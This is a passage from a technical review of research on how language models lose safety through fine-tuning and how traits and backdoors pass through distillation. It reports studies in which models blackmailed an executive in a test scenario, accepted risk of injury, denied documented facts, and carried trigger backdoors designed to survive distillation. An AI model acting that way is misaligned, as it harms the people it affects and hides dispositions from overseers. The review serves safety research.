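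To see what had changed inside the model, they converted its activations after each layer $\ell$ into token scores. They then compared the highest score among refusal words, $\mathcal{R}$, with the highest among compliance words, $\mathcal{C}$:

$$m_\ell = \max_{t \in \mathcal{R}} z_\ell(t) - \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_\ell(t)$$

In the safe model, the margin $m_\ell$ became positive in the late layers. After fine-tuning, the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but those of compliance words rose earlier and higher, so the margin stayed negative. On this interpretation, the fine-tuned model still detects when a request calls for refusal, but its last layers no longer turn that into a refusal.

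The supporting evidence is uneven:

- Ten safety examples brought ASR back to 0% after the 100-example training, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000 examples. This suggests that the earlier safety training left something behind, but the comparison that would settle it is a model that never had any.
- Starting the reply with "I'm sorry" cut ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. The same trick works on base models, so it cannot show that earlier safety training survived.
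- Copying the activations after the final layer from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. But a model computes its next token almost directly from those activations, so the copy would carry over nearly any difference between the two models. It is more informative that copying from earlier layers had less effect.
- In the last layer, the probability of a refusal became 11.2 times as sensitive to small weight changes, by a measure based on squared gradients. The probability of a correct science answer became only 1.2 times as sensitive. However, the gradient for a refusal also grows when the refusal becomes less likely, so some of the increase may be a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

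Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, address a different puzzle. If safety depends on only a few directions among billions of weights, an unrelated update should almost always miss them. A random update in $n$ dimensions puts on average only $d/n$ of its squared length into any $d$ of them. But training takes many steps, and the gradient changes along the way. The paper proves that if the curvature of the new task's loss pushes the weights toward the sensitive directions, the movement along them grows at least in proportion to $\gamma t^2$, where $t$ is training time and $\gamma$ is the strength of the push. Harm grows with the square of that movement:

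$$\text{loss of safety} \gtrsim \lambda \gamma^2 t^4$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how sensitive safety is to movement in those directions. Early in training, doubling $t$ multiplies this lower bound by 16, so safety can look stable and then fail quickly. A defence that only checks whether the first updates avoid the sensitive directions would miss the problem. The theorem describes what happens if the push exists, but does not establish how often ordinary tasks produce one.

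The size of the damage also depends on when and how researchers measure it. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters on four small models and tested them after each of five passes over the data. Safety generally fell in the first two passes and then improved. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they began. Some models trained on multiple-choice questions answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the automatic judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe.

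### Safety from pretraining

If safety training after pretraining is shallow, one remedy is to start earlier. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web documents for harmfulness from 0 to 5. They rewrote documents scoring 1 to 3 as text that explains a sensitive subject in context. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism. They turned documents scoring 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and then into articles about the ethics involved. They also inserted a warning tag at random points in unsafe text. The resulting model, SafeLM, has 1.7 billion parameters.

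They tested each ingredient by giving the models the usual chat and safety training, fine-tuning them on GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems, and then measuring ASR:

| Pretraining data | ASR after GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8 |
| Documents with a score of 0 only | 43.8 |
| Plus rewritten documents | 33.6 |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1 |
| Plus moral education | 20.0 |
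| Plus warning tags | about 8 |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe. Filtering worked well against dangerous knowledge in *Deep Ignorance* and DETER, but a model has to learn to refuse, and harmless documents contain few examples of refusal. The timing of the tags also mattered. When the researchers used them only during the later chat training, the attack success rate after fine-tuning on GSM8K was about 30%.

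### Passing that safety to an ordinary model

Pretraining is too expensive to repeat for every model, so Shang and colleagues asked whether an ordinary model could learn SafeLM's durable safety by distillation. Their teacher was the base version of SafeLM. Their first student was SmolLM2, an ordinary model with the same size and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens).

The student wrote two answers, of up to 256 tokens each, to every prompt from SafeLM's safety data. At each position $l$, the loss compared the student's probabilities $p_l$ with the teacher's $q_l$ over the student's 16 most likely tokens:

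$$L = \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_l D(p_l\,\|\,q_l)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{util}}$$

This is reverse KL on the student's own text. $L_{\text{util}}$ is the ordinary text-prediction loss on a mixture of chat and safety examples. The student needs this training because base SafeLM was never trained to hold a conversation. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.7.

They compared this student with three others that also began as SmolLM2:

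- One had only the ordinary chat and safety training.
- Another learned on-policy from a teacher whose safety came from ordinary safety training.
- The last learned off-policy, from text that SafeLM wrote.

They also tested SafeLM itself after the same chat and safety training. They then fine-tuned every model for one pass over GSM8K. The table gives the average ASR on four sets of harmful requests and the average score on four ability tests before the fine-tuning, all in percent. The rise in ASR is in percentage points.

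| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Rise | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 27.42 |
| Ordinary safety training | 2.58 | 14.16 | 11.58 | 48.00 |
| On-policy, ordinary teacher | 1.78 | 15.82 | 14.04 | 48.12 |
| Off-policy, SafeLM teacher | 0.31 | 15.47 | 15.16 | 46.51 |
| On-policy, SafeLM teacher | 0.16 | 5.16 | 5.00 | 48.20 |

Before fine-tuning, the off-policy student looked almost as safe as the best one. Afterwards it was less safe than a student with no distillation, a decline that a test at release would have missed. The student that learned on-policy from SafeLM had the lowest ASR of the four students on every set of requests, not just on average.

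Neither the SafeLM teacher nor on-policy training was enough alone. It is less clear which part of on-policy training helped, because the off-policy student was also trained with forward KL instead of reverse KL.

The source of the text plausibly matters because on-policy distillation trains the student on its own continuations, including bad ones, with the teacher correcting it at every token. The refusals in the 2024 experiment that begin halfway through a harmful answer work in a similar way. Shang and colleagues looked at places where the original SmolLM2 continued a harmful prompt with a harmful word. On-policy distillation made several of those words much less likely, nearly as unlikely as in SafeLM, while ordinary safety training had little effect on them.

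The comparison with the teacher's ability is less impressive than it looks, because SafeLM scored barely above chance. It got 26.6% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 21.1% on a five-option test of common sense, where guessing gives 20%. Ordinary safety training is a more useful comparison. It gave 48.00% against the student's 48.20%, so the added durability did not noticeably lower scores on these tests. SafeLM's weakness may also make it look safer than it is, since a model that can barely answer questions may fail to give a useful harmful answer.

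Maini and colleagues, however, reported that SafeLM performed about as well as a model trained on raw web text. The two results need not conflict, because Shang and colleagues compared SafeLM with the released SmolLM2, which may differ from it in more than safety data.

### Larger students and other kinds of input

Shang and colleagues also used SafeLM to teach two larger Llama models, whose different tokenizer makes it difficult to compare probabilities. For example, SafeLM treats "ammonium" as one token, while Llama splits it into "ammon" and "ium", so matching tokens by position pairs the wrong ones after that word. The researchers used an existing method, GOLD, which first groups the tokens that cover the same text. It then compares the probabilities of tokens found in both vocabularies directly, and compares the rest only by ranking their probabilities by size.

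| Student | Training | ASR before | ASR after | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion | Ordinary safety training | 0.55 | 18.74 | 51.29 |
| Llama, 3 billion | Distillation by position | 1.05 | 23.58 | 49.12 |
| Llama, 3 billion | Distillation with GOLD | 1.70 | 11.57 | 51.10 |
| Llama, 8 billion | Ordinary safety training | 0.47 | 16.66 | 52.08 |
| Llama, 8 billion | Distillation with GOLD | 0.44 | 11.86 | 54.51 |

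The benefit was smaller than for SmolLM2, and on one of the four sets of requests the 8-billion-parameter student did slightly worse than its counterpart with ordinary safety training (18% against 15%). Still, a weak teacher made the safety of a much more capable student last longer without reducing the student's ability.

The loss term on chat data also helped safety. When the researchers removed it from the smaller Llama's training, the attack success rate rose by 13.49 points instead of 9.87, and ability fell by almost four points.

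Another test used a Qwen student model that takes both images and text. SafeLM cannot process images, so it scored only text, while the student also trained on a standard set of safety examples with images. Fine-tuning on science questions then raised the student's ASR on harmful image requests from 0% to 8.8%. For a model trained on the image safety examples but without distillation, ASR rose from 0% to 33.3%.

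All these results come from one teacher and mostly from one pass of harmless fine-tuning. In experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, safety was often worst after one or two passes, so the gap between the students could be different after five.

### Harmless data, harmful data and old weights

The distilled SmolLM2 student kept most of its safety after fine-tuning on GSM8K, although it started from ordinary pretrained weights. This looks inconsistent with Lee and colleagues' oracle-matching result, but the later training was different, as it was for the biology student. Lee and colleagues trained directly on the undesired data, whereas GSM8K contains no harmful answers.

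Shang and colleagues ran an experiment that lies between the two. They replaced part of GSM8K with harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and kept the total number of examples constant. They then measured ASR on 500 other BeaverTails questions, with a different judge from the main tests:

- With no harmful data, ASR was 21.4% for the distilled student and 38.4% for the model with ordinary safety training.
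- With 10% harmful data, the figures were 51.0% and 57.4%.
- With 20% or more, the two models were about equally unsafe.

SafeLM reached only 23.2% with 20% harmful data and 40.8% with 40%.

One would expect this if distillation had changed how the student responds without removing its old ability to give harmful answers. The new responses would then survive unrelated training, but harmful examples could bring the old ones back. SafeLM never had SmolLM2's weights and resisted harmful fine-tuning for longer, which fits this explanation, but its lower general ability could also explain part of the difference. Distilling SafeLM into a student with random weights and repeating the harmful fine-tuning would help separate the two explanations.

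The distilled student's results also varied by benchmark. Its first figure was 21.4%, but its attack success rate (ASR) on the four main test sets was 5.16% after training on the same arithmetic problems. Although it was safer than its competitor on both measures, neither number is its general rate of harmful answers.

### Making the later fine-tuning gentler

In the methods described so far, the model's developer protects its refusals. Someone who fine-tunes the model and wants to keep its refusals can also protect them.

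One way is to change the training text. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the model first rewrites the training answers in its own words. It receives each question $x$ with the original answer $y$ as a reference, and writes a new answer:

$$\tilde y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y)$$

For mathematics, the researchers kept the new answer only if it reached the same result as the original, and otherwise used the original. They then did ordinary fine-tuning on these answers. The unchanged starting model writes the new answers, so this is off-policy self-distillation with the reference answer as the extra information.

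Yang and colleagues tested it on a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters, using LoRA. The table shows the results on GSM8K, in percent. A "safe reply" contains a standard refusal phrase, and the jailbreak test adds text designed to prevent a refusal. The last row shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Measure | Before | Original answers | Rewritten answers |
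|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic accuracy | 29.4 | 31.9 | 34.4 |
| Safe replies | 99.8 | 82.1 | 87.1 |
| Safe replies, jailbreak test | 88.9 | 54.8 | 65.6 |
| Preferred answers | 66.0 | 23.4 | 66.7 |

Rewriting the short GSM8K solutions in the model's own style fully protected the quality of its ordinary answers but recovered less than a third of the lost safety. Two problems could explain this. The original solutions may teach the model a new style, which rewriting avoids. But the rewritten solutions still contain only examples of complying with requests and no refusals, which may also weaken the model's safety.

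The scoring may exaggerate the loss of safety, because it counts a harmless reply as unsafe if it lacks a refusal phrase. When Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama 2 model on GSM8K and had GPT-4 judge the replies, the attack success rate rose only from 1.5% to 3.3%. They also used different requests and training settings, so the judge is not the only possible reason for the smaller rise.

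Their own remedy was to leave the text alone and change the loss, so that the opening tokens could not move far. At token $t$, it multiplies the usual gradient by

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the model before fine-tuning. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as training makes the token more likely. The researchers set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If training triples a token's probability, the weight falls to 0.2 with $\beta_t = 2$ but only to about 0.95 with $\beta_t = 0.1$. This keeps the opening of the answer close to the original while allowing the rest to change.

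On a dataset of conversation summaries, ordinary fine-tuning raised the Llama 2 model's attack success rate (ASR) from 1.5% to 23.4%, while the new loss held it to 3.2% with almost the same summary quality. On GSM8K, the new loss reduced arithmetic accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4% for Llama 2, but did not reduce it for Gemma. After training on 100 harmful examples, the new loss limited ASR to 4.6%. It only helps when a company that sells fine-tuning controls the loss, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can use the ordinary one.

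Fine-tuning with LoRA is a simpler way to limit the loss of safety. Guo, Chen and colleagues repeated their test with LoRA adapters on the Llama model that had 10,000 extra safety examples. After 100 Alpaca examples, its ASR was 11.0%, compared with 59.6% after full-weight training. With LoRA, ASR rose to 31.2% after 5,000 examples, so the protection weakens as the data grow. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also found a substantial loss of safety after LoRA training on GSM8K. Its own method, which tries to preserve the internal geometry behind refusals, kept much more of the safety. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss as ordinary forgetting and adapts methods from continual learning, which studies how to train a model on new tasks without losing old ones.

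*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used one of the newer on-policy methods to add safety to reasoning models. The model answers a prompt, and a frozen copy of it with extra safety instructions scores every token of the answer. With the same data, this gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than off-policy self-distillation or an outside teacher. The advantage was largest in small models, at 8.85 points for one with 1.5 billion parameters.

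That experiment concerns adding safety without losing reasoning, the reverse of learning a task without losing safety. The method also made most of its changes near the early tokens where a model begins to comply or refuse. Later fine-tuning disturbs those tokens most, so the new safety might be easy to lose. Thinking Machines' experiment with company documents is closer to this problem, since on-policy distillation from the original model restored most of the lost ability to follow instructions. ROPD similarly repairs refusals after fine-tuning.

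The easiest protection for a well-meaning user may be to train the model on a few refusals too. Mixing them into the task data helps only partly. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on Alpaca, adding 500 safety examples lowered its rate of the worst replies from 31.8% to 19.7%, still far above the original 5.5%. Adding them afterwards worked better for Guo, Chen and colleagues, whose ten examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%. But their models had also started at 0%, and fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was enough to undo that, so a user who fine-tunes the model again should expect to repeat the repair.

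## Unintended teacher traits and whether later training removes them

Developers want a student to copy refusals, but it can also acquire unintended traits, meaning dispositions it picks up from training data that don't mention them. For example, training on lists of numbers can make a student prefer owls, and training on worked science problems can make it more willing to risk injuring people. Reading the data won't reveal such a trait, and developers who don't know about it can't target it in later training.

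### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described the most surprising case in 2025, and *Nature* published their work in 2026. They called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models:

1. Tell a teacher in its system prompt that it loves wolves, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
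2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a student, which starts as a copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. Leave out the system prompt about wolves.
4. Ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

In the best case with Qwen2.5's default system prompt, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. Cloud and colleagues found similar effects when the teacher wrote programs or step-by-step reasoning, and when the teacher's trait was harmful. The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student shared a base model.

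There is a short mathematical argument for why a shared base model matters. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. On any input, the teacher's outputs change by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how sensitive each output is to each weight. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, with learning rate $\eta$, its weights change by

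$$s = \eta\, J^\top J \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \cdot s = \eta\, \|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, and it moves partly along it whenever that change affects the outputs the student copies, whatever the inputs are about. If a gradient step made the teacher like wolves more, a student that copies only numbers from the teacher will also come to like wolves slightly more.

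For example, suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$. Its number output is $a+b$ and its liking for wolves is $a$. Training raises the teacher's $a$ by 1, so its number output also rises by 1. A student that starts with the teacher's original weights is trained only on the number output, and gradient descent raises both of its weights by 0.5. It then matches the teacher's numbers exactly and has gained half of the teacher's new liking for wolves. If a student from another family instead computes its number output as $b-a$, training it to match the same rise raises $b$ by 0.5 and lowers $a$ by 0.5, so its liking for wolves falls by 0.5.

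*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the argument covers only the first step, near the shared starting point. Real distillation takes many steps, and a teacher that has moved far from the start may pass on a smaller share of its change. The argument therefore shows why transfer can happen, but not how much to expect. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) studies a simple case in a small network with two sets of outputs, one for a task and one without any meaning. The teacher trains on the task, and the student still learns something about it by copying only the teacher's meaningless outputs on random noise.

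Blank, Bhatia and colleagues traced most of the effect in language models to a single direction in the model's activations (*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, 2026). They measured the average shift in activations caused by a system prompt about an animal. The trait almost entirely failed to transfer when they removed this shift while the teacher wrote its numbers, but it did transfer when they added the shift without the prompt. The student developed a similar shift, and undoing it removed more than half of the student's new preference. This helps explain why some traits don't transfer. In Qwen2.5, the shifts for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not make the model name those animals, and students did not inherit those preferences.

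The effect is fragile in open models. Nief and colleagues found that it grew and then shrank as they increased the rank of the LoRA adapter, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of preferences with full-weight training. Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1, and even the Qwen student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in only 12.9% without the system prompt it had seen during training. It is less clear whether LoRA explains the original results on OpenAI's models, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

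Demonstrations with numbers also usually need tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. Ordinary answers are a more practical concern, because developers are unlikely to distil a model on lists of numbers and traits seem to pass more easily through ordinary answers.

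### How much of a harmful trait passes on

Konig and colleagues measured this for weakened refusals. They subtracted the refusal direction from a teacher's activations at several strengths and had the teacher answer 1,000 harmless prompts. They then fine-tuned copies of the original model on the answers. A control student learned from the unmodified teacher's answers to the same prompts. They defined the transfer ratio as

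$$\tau = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{student}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{control student}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{modified teacher}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{original teacher}}}$$

A ratio of 0 means the student inherited none of the damage, and a ratio of 1 means it inherited all of it. The table gives ASR in percent. For Qwen2.5 at the greatest strength, the ratio is $(60-6)/(92-4) = 0.61$.

| Strength | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student | Ratio | Llama 2 teacher | Llama 2 student | Ratio |
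|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | | 1 | 2 | |
| 0.10 | 23 | 12 | 0.32 | 14 | 1 | −0.08 |
| 0.15 | 59 | 25 | 0.35 | 45 | 5 | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 83 | 41 | 0.44 | 94 | 25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 92 | 60 | 0.61 | 97 | 33 | 0.32 |

The Llama 2 student stayed safe until its teacher complied with nearly everything, while the Qwen2.5 student became steadily less safe. A weaker teacher signal can't fully explain this difference, because a Llama 2 teacher with an ASR of 45% had less effect on its student than a Qwen2.5 teacher with an ASR of 23%. But the experiment had no control with random disturbances to the teacher's activations. Some of the damage may therefore come from the disturbance itself, especially for Llama 2 at the highest strength, where 19% of the teacher's outputs were degenerate.

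Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found larger effects with teachers that they had fine-tuned on harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice. The students started from the same base model and learned on harmless prompts about many other subjects. For off-policy training, the researchers first used a model judge to remove any misaligned answers by the teacher. With Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), the teachers gave misaligned answers to 83.3% of the test questions on average, and the original model to 6.7%. The students' rates were:

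- 57.6% after fine-tuning on the teacher's text
- 67.2% after on-policy distillation
- 71.5% after off-policy distillation on the teacher's probabilities.

On-policy distillation, which made copied refusals last longer in Shang and colleagues' experiments, also passes on harmful traits. This happened even when the student's own misaligned answers were removed before each update. The choice of prompts mattered more than this filtering. When students learned from the same teachers on mathematics problems, their rates were only 24% to 32%, although there were six times as many problems as everyday prompts.

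### Imprinting

In these experiments, the teacher and student shared a base model. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) found that a trait can also pass between different base models, through correct answers to science questions.

The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3, a model with 32 billion parameters, on 22 unfinished sentences about difficult decisions. One sentence concerned a change with a two percent chance of injuring someone. The harm-avoiding version learned to hold the change until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting version learned to treat the risk as low enough to proceed. During training, the researchers disturbed each model's activations to push it toward the opposite ending. This form of adversarial training makes the disposition stronger.

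To measure the result, they used ManagerBench, a test in which a model runs some operation and must choose between its goal and people's safety. In one scenario, a delivery company can halve its delivery times by accepting a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Harm avoidance, the share of such scenarios in which the model chooses safety, was 50.6% for the original Qwen3, 24.9% for the harm-accepting version and 56.3% for the harm-avoiding one. Their scores on general ability and on refusing harmful requests did not differ significantly from the original's, so a standard refusal test would not have distinguished the teachers.

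The original model and both versions then answered the same science questions. Tang and Yen kept the 6,943 questions that every version could answer correctly and fine-tuned a separate student on each teacher's answers. The data contained no harmful requests or refusals. The table shows the students' harm avoidance in percent, with the gap between the last two students in percentage points.

| Student | Before distillation | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap |
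|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 35.3 | 45.6 | 31.0 | 58.7 | 27.7 |
| Ministral (8 billion) | 14.0 | 25.1 | 18.9 | 34.2 | 15.2 |
| Granite 4.1 (8 billion) | 24.1 | 44.7 | 28.1 | 51.5 | 23.5 |

The gap between the two teachers was 31.4 points, so the Qwen2.5 and Granite students inherited most of it. However, the students' gaps in this run were the largest the researchers saw. When they repeated the training with two other random seeds, the gaps were 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5, and 18.6 and 16.7 points for Granite.

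Distillation from the original teacher also raised harm avoidance in every student. As a result, the Ministral and Granite students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm more often than they had before distillation. A developer who only compared either student before and after distillation would have seen an improvement and missed the teacher's influence.

The harm-avoiding teacher's students also became more cautious in general. In some ManagerBench scenarios, only property is at risk and the sensible choice is to pursue the goal. Granite made that choice 94.7% of the time before distillation and 81.7% afterwards.

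Transfer was weaker when Tang and Yen built the teachers from a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The gap was 13.6 points for Qwen2.5, 6.0 for Ministral and only 0.3 for Granite. A smaller difference between the teachers probably doesn't explain the weaker transfer, because the Mistral teachers differed by 26.8 points, nearly as much as the Qwen3 teachers. With either set of teachers, the students showed no consistent pattern in refusing harmful requests. A student can therefore acquire a disposition about one kind of decision without its safety changing more broadly.

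### What carries the trait

The argument about shared weights can't explain imprinting, because the students had different base models. Tang and Yen looked for the signal in the words of the answers. At each position, they gave both teachers the same text and recorded the word that each thought most likely to come next. The teachers disagreed at about 2% of positions, and Tang and Yen then trained students without counting those positions in the loss:

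| Positions left out of the loss | Gap, Qwen2.5 | Gap, Granite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 23.5 |
| Random 2% | 27.1 | 26.1 |
| Where the teachers disagreed | 19.6 | 9.5 |

For Granite, these few words seem to carry more than half of the effect. The evidence for Qwen2.5 is weaker, since changing the random seed altered its gap just as much. In earlier work with numbers, Schrodi and colleagues found that leaving out such positions removed most of the effect, so more of the signal in ordinary answers must lie at other positions.

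Most of the words look harmless, but some resemble the teachers' training data. The harm-accepting teacher disagreed with the other most often on words such as "spread", "how" and "round", and the harm-avoiding teacher on words such as "hold", "outcome" and "alone". Each word appears in the sentence endings its teacher had learned. The teachers may have carried vocabulary from the 22 decisions into their science answers, where a student from any family could learn it. This doesn't prove that these words changed the students' decisions.

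Rewriting the answers did not remove the trait. Tang and Yen had each of the three student models paraphrase the teachers' answers before training. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, students trained on the harm-avoiding teacher's answers still avoided harm more often than those trained on the harm-accepting teacher's. With Granite as the student, the gap was 22.2 points after Qwen2.5 rewrote the answers, 14.7 after Ministral did and 7.3 after Granite did. The rewriter could also add its own trait. When Ministral, the least harm-avoiding of the three, rewrote the answers, the Qwen2.5 students became 10 to 27 points less harm-avoiding than before distillation, whichever teacher had written the originals.

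The paraphrases were close to the originals, which may explain why the signal survived here when paraphrasing destroys it in some other subliminal learning experiments. After Qwen2.5 rewrote the answers, more than 90% of the words on which the teachers had disagreed remained, and the teachers disagreed again on almost two thirds of those.

Tang and Yen also tried on-policy distillation, and the gap averaged 7.4 points for Qwen2.5 and 9.1 for Granite over three runs. A trait can therefore reach a student that never trains on the teacher's text. The on-policy runs used a learning rate ten times lower, so these smaller gaps do not show that on-policy distillation is safer.

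### Traits that survive filtering

Tang and Yen gave their teachers a trait on purpose. In 2026 other researchers studied "hereditary" traits, which released models already had. They fine-tuned students from different model families on a teacher's answers to 20,000 ordinary prompts, then tried to block the traits by removing the answers that showed them.

**Distress.** Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) tends to express despair when a user keeps saying that it is wrong. A Qwen base model trained on Gemma's answers did so too, though much more mildly. Its average distress score was 0.68 out of 10 after the researchers removed every answer that a judge had flagged for negative emotion. Running the judge several times removed twice as many answers but lowered the score only to 0.63. Both scores were well above that of a student that had learned from a Llama model.

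**Censorship.** A Qwen model denied documented facts about politically sensitive events in China about 44% of the time. A small Llama model did so about 1% of the time before it learned from Qwen and about 35% afterwards, even though the researchers had removed the only four China-related answers from the set of 20,000.

**Blackmail.** In a well-known test scenario, Gemma 4 blackmailed an executive almost every time. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family went from blackmailing in about 5% of runs to 26%. Two smaller students, a Qwen and a Llama model, showed almost no increase, although the Llama model was often too incoherent to carry out the task.

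Adding or replacing answers worked better than deleting them. Removing the role-play prompts, which made up 4% of the data, left Nemotron's blackmail rate at 26%. Replacing the answers to those prompts with a better-behaved model's answers cut it to 8.7%. In the censorship experiment, adding 660 questions about China with an honest model's answers cut the denial rate to about 5%, while the same questions with Qwen's answers raised it to 48%. Both remedies require knowing which prompts matter, and the link between role-play and blackmail was not obvious in advance.

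It is still unclear why these traits pass on. Subliminal learning is unlikely because the base models differ. The students may instead generalise from related behaviour that the filters do not catch, such as the way a teacher discusses politics in general.

### Inherited backdoors

A backdoor is harder to inherit, because a backdoored teacher behaves normally on almost every prompt. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled six existing backdoored Llama 2 teachers into clean students, using a public set of harmless instructions. When the trigger was present, the teachers complied with 10% to 93% of harmful requests, and the students with less than 6%. The triggers hardly ever appeared in the instructions, so the students had almost nothing to learn the backdoor from.

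This is only limited reassurance, because backdoors can be designed to survive distillation. When De Muri and colleagues designed such backdoors, the attack success rate in the student models reached about 60% when the trigger was present. The researchers did not need to know exactly which data the student's developer would use.

Some of these students became less safe with or without the trigger, instead of acquiring a real backdoor. A Mistral student with a Llama 2 teacher complied with 20.7% of harmful requests with the trigger and 21.1% without it. A harmless backdoor that made the model answer in French transferred much more cleanly between the same two models, with the student answering in French 68.6% of the time with the trigger and 3.3% without it.

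### What later training removes

Tang and Yen provide the most direct test of whether later training removes an inherited trait. They took the Qwen2.5 and Granite students of the original and harm-accepting teachers and gave each student one of three kinds of further training:

- General DPO used 5,000 pairs of answers from a public safety dataset, with the safer answer preferred.
- Targeted DPO used 5,000 pairs about decisions like those in ManagerBench.
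- Safety fine-tuning used 5,000 safety answers from the same public dataset as general DPO, without the rejected answers.

The table gives harm avoidance in percent and the gap in percentage points. These gaps are smaller than the earlier ones because the comparison is now with the original teacher's student rather than the harm-avoiding teacher's student.

| Student | Later training | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Gap |
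|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | None | 45.6 | 31.0 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | General DPO | 52.1 | 39.3 | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | Targeted DPO | 54.0 | 38.9 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | Safety fine-tuning | 3.1 | 3.5 | −0.4 |
| Granite | None | 44.7 | 28.1 | 16.6 |
| Granite | General DPO | 72.5 | 65.5 | 7.0 |
| Granite | Targeted DPO | 62.6 | 55.0 | 7.6 |
| Granite | Safety fine-tuning | 7.6 | 4.1 | 3.5 |

General DPO made every student more harm-avoiding. In Qwen2.5 it improved both students by similar amounts, so the gap between them barely changed. In Granite it removed more than half of the gap and left the harm-accepting teacher's student far more harm-avoiding than the other student had been before DPO. Later training can therefore make a student acceptably safe while the teacher's influence remains measurable.

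The targeted version did no better at reducing the gap, even though its examples closely resembled the test, but it kept more of the students' willingness to accept damage to property. Each of these figures comes from a single training run. Changing only the random seed changed a student's harm avoidance by as much as 9 points, so the small changes in the Qwen2.5 gap mean little.

Safety fine-tuning closed most of the gap only by making all four students accept harm almost every time. It also raised the Qwen2.5 students' attack success rate on HarmBench from about 21% to 60%. Zhang and colleagues' students had similarly become less safe after learning from another model's safety answers. But the safety fine-tuning here used a learning rate 20 times higher than DPO did, and the Qwen2.5 students' accuracy on science questions fell by 13 to 15 points. So the result may reflect unusually aggressive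 training more than a general weakness of safety fine-tuning.

Another test suggests that DPO changed how the students responded to obvious warnings more than how they judged an action. The models had to complete a task with software tools, one of which was harmful. When the harmful tool had an alarming name, DPO cut the rate at which the harm-accepting teacher's Granite student used it from 74.7% to 26.4%. When the same tool had an innocent name, the rate fell only from 86.4% to 70.4%, although the description still stated the harmful consequences. Even the first improvement is uncertain, because the test counts unfinished tasks as safe and this student left more than half of its tasks unfinished.

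Askin and colleagues report much more complete removal. They fine-tuned models on harmful answers in one narrow area, then trained them on ordinary prompts with an aligned teacher. Misalignment fell almost to the level of the original model, whether the models learned from the teacher's text, from its probabilities or on-policy. Direct fine-tuning on good answers also worked, even when the answers concerned a different subject and kind of task.

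The two results measure different things. Askin and colleagues' models had learned their misbehaviour directly from harmful examples, not from another model's harmless answers. Before that, they had been through extensive safety training, which the researchers suggest made alignment easier to restore. A return to normal outputs also does not mean that the disposition is gone, because Lee and colleagues' oracle-matching experiment showed that two models with nearly the same outputs can relearn an ability at very different speeds.

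Changing the distillation data may be easier than repairing the student afterwards. Tang and Yen replaced some of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the original teacher's answers to the same questions. Replacing half was enough to make the Qwen2.5 student's harm avoidance statistically indistinguishable from that of a student trained only on the original teacher's answers. The Granite student needed three quarters replaced. This method requires a second teacher without the trait, and a developer who doesn't suspect the first teacher has no reason to look for one.

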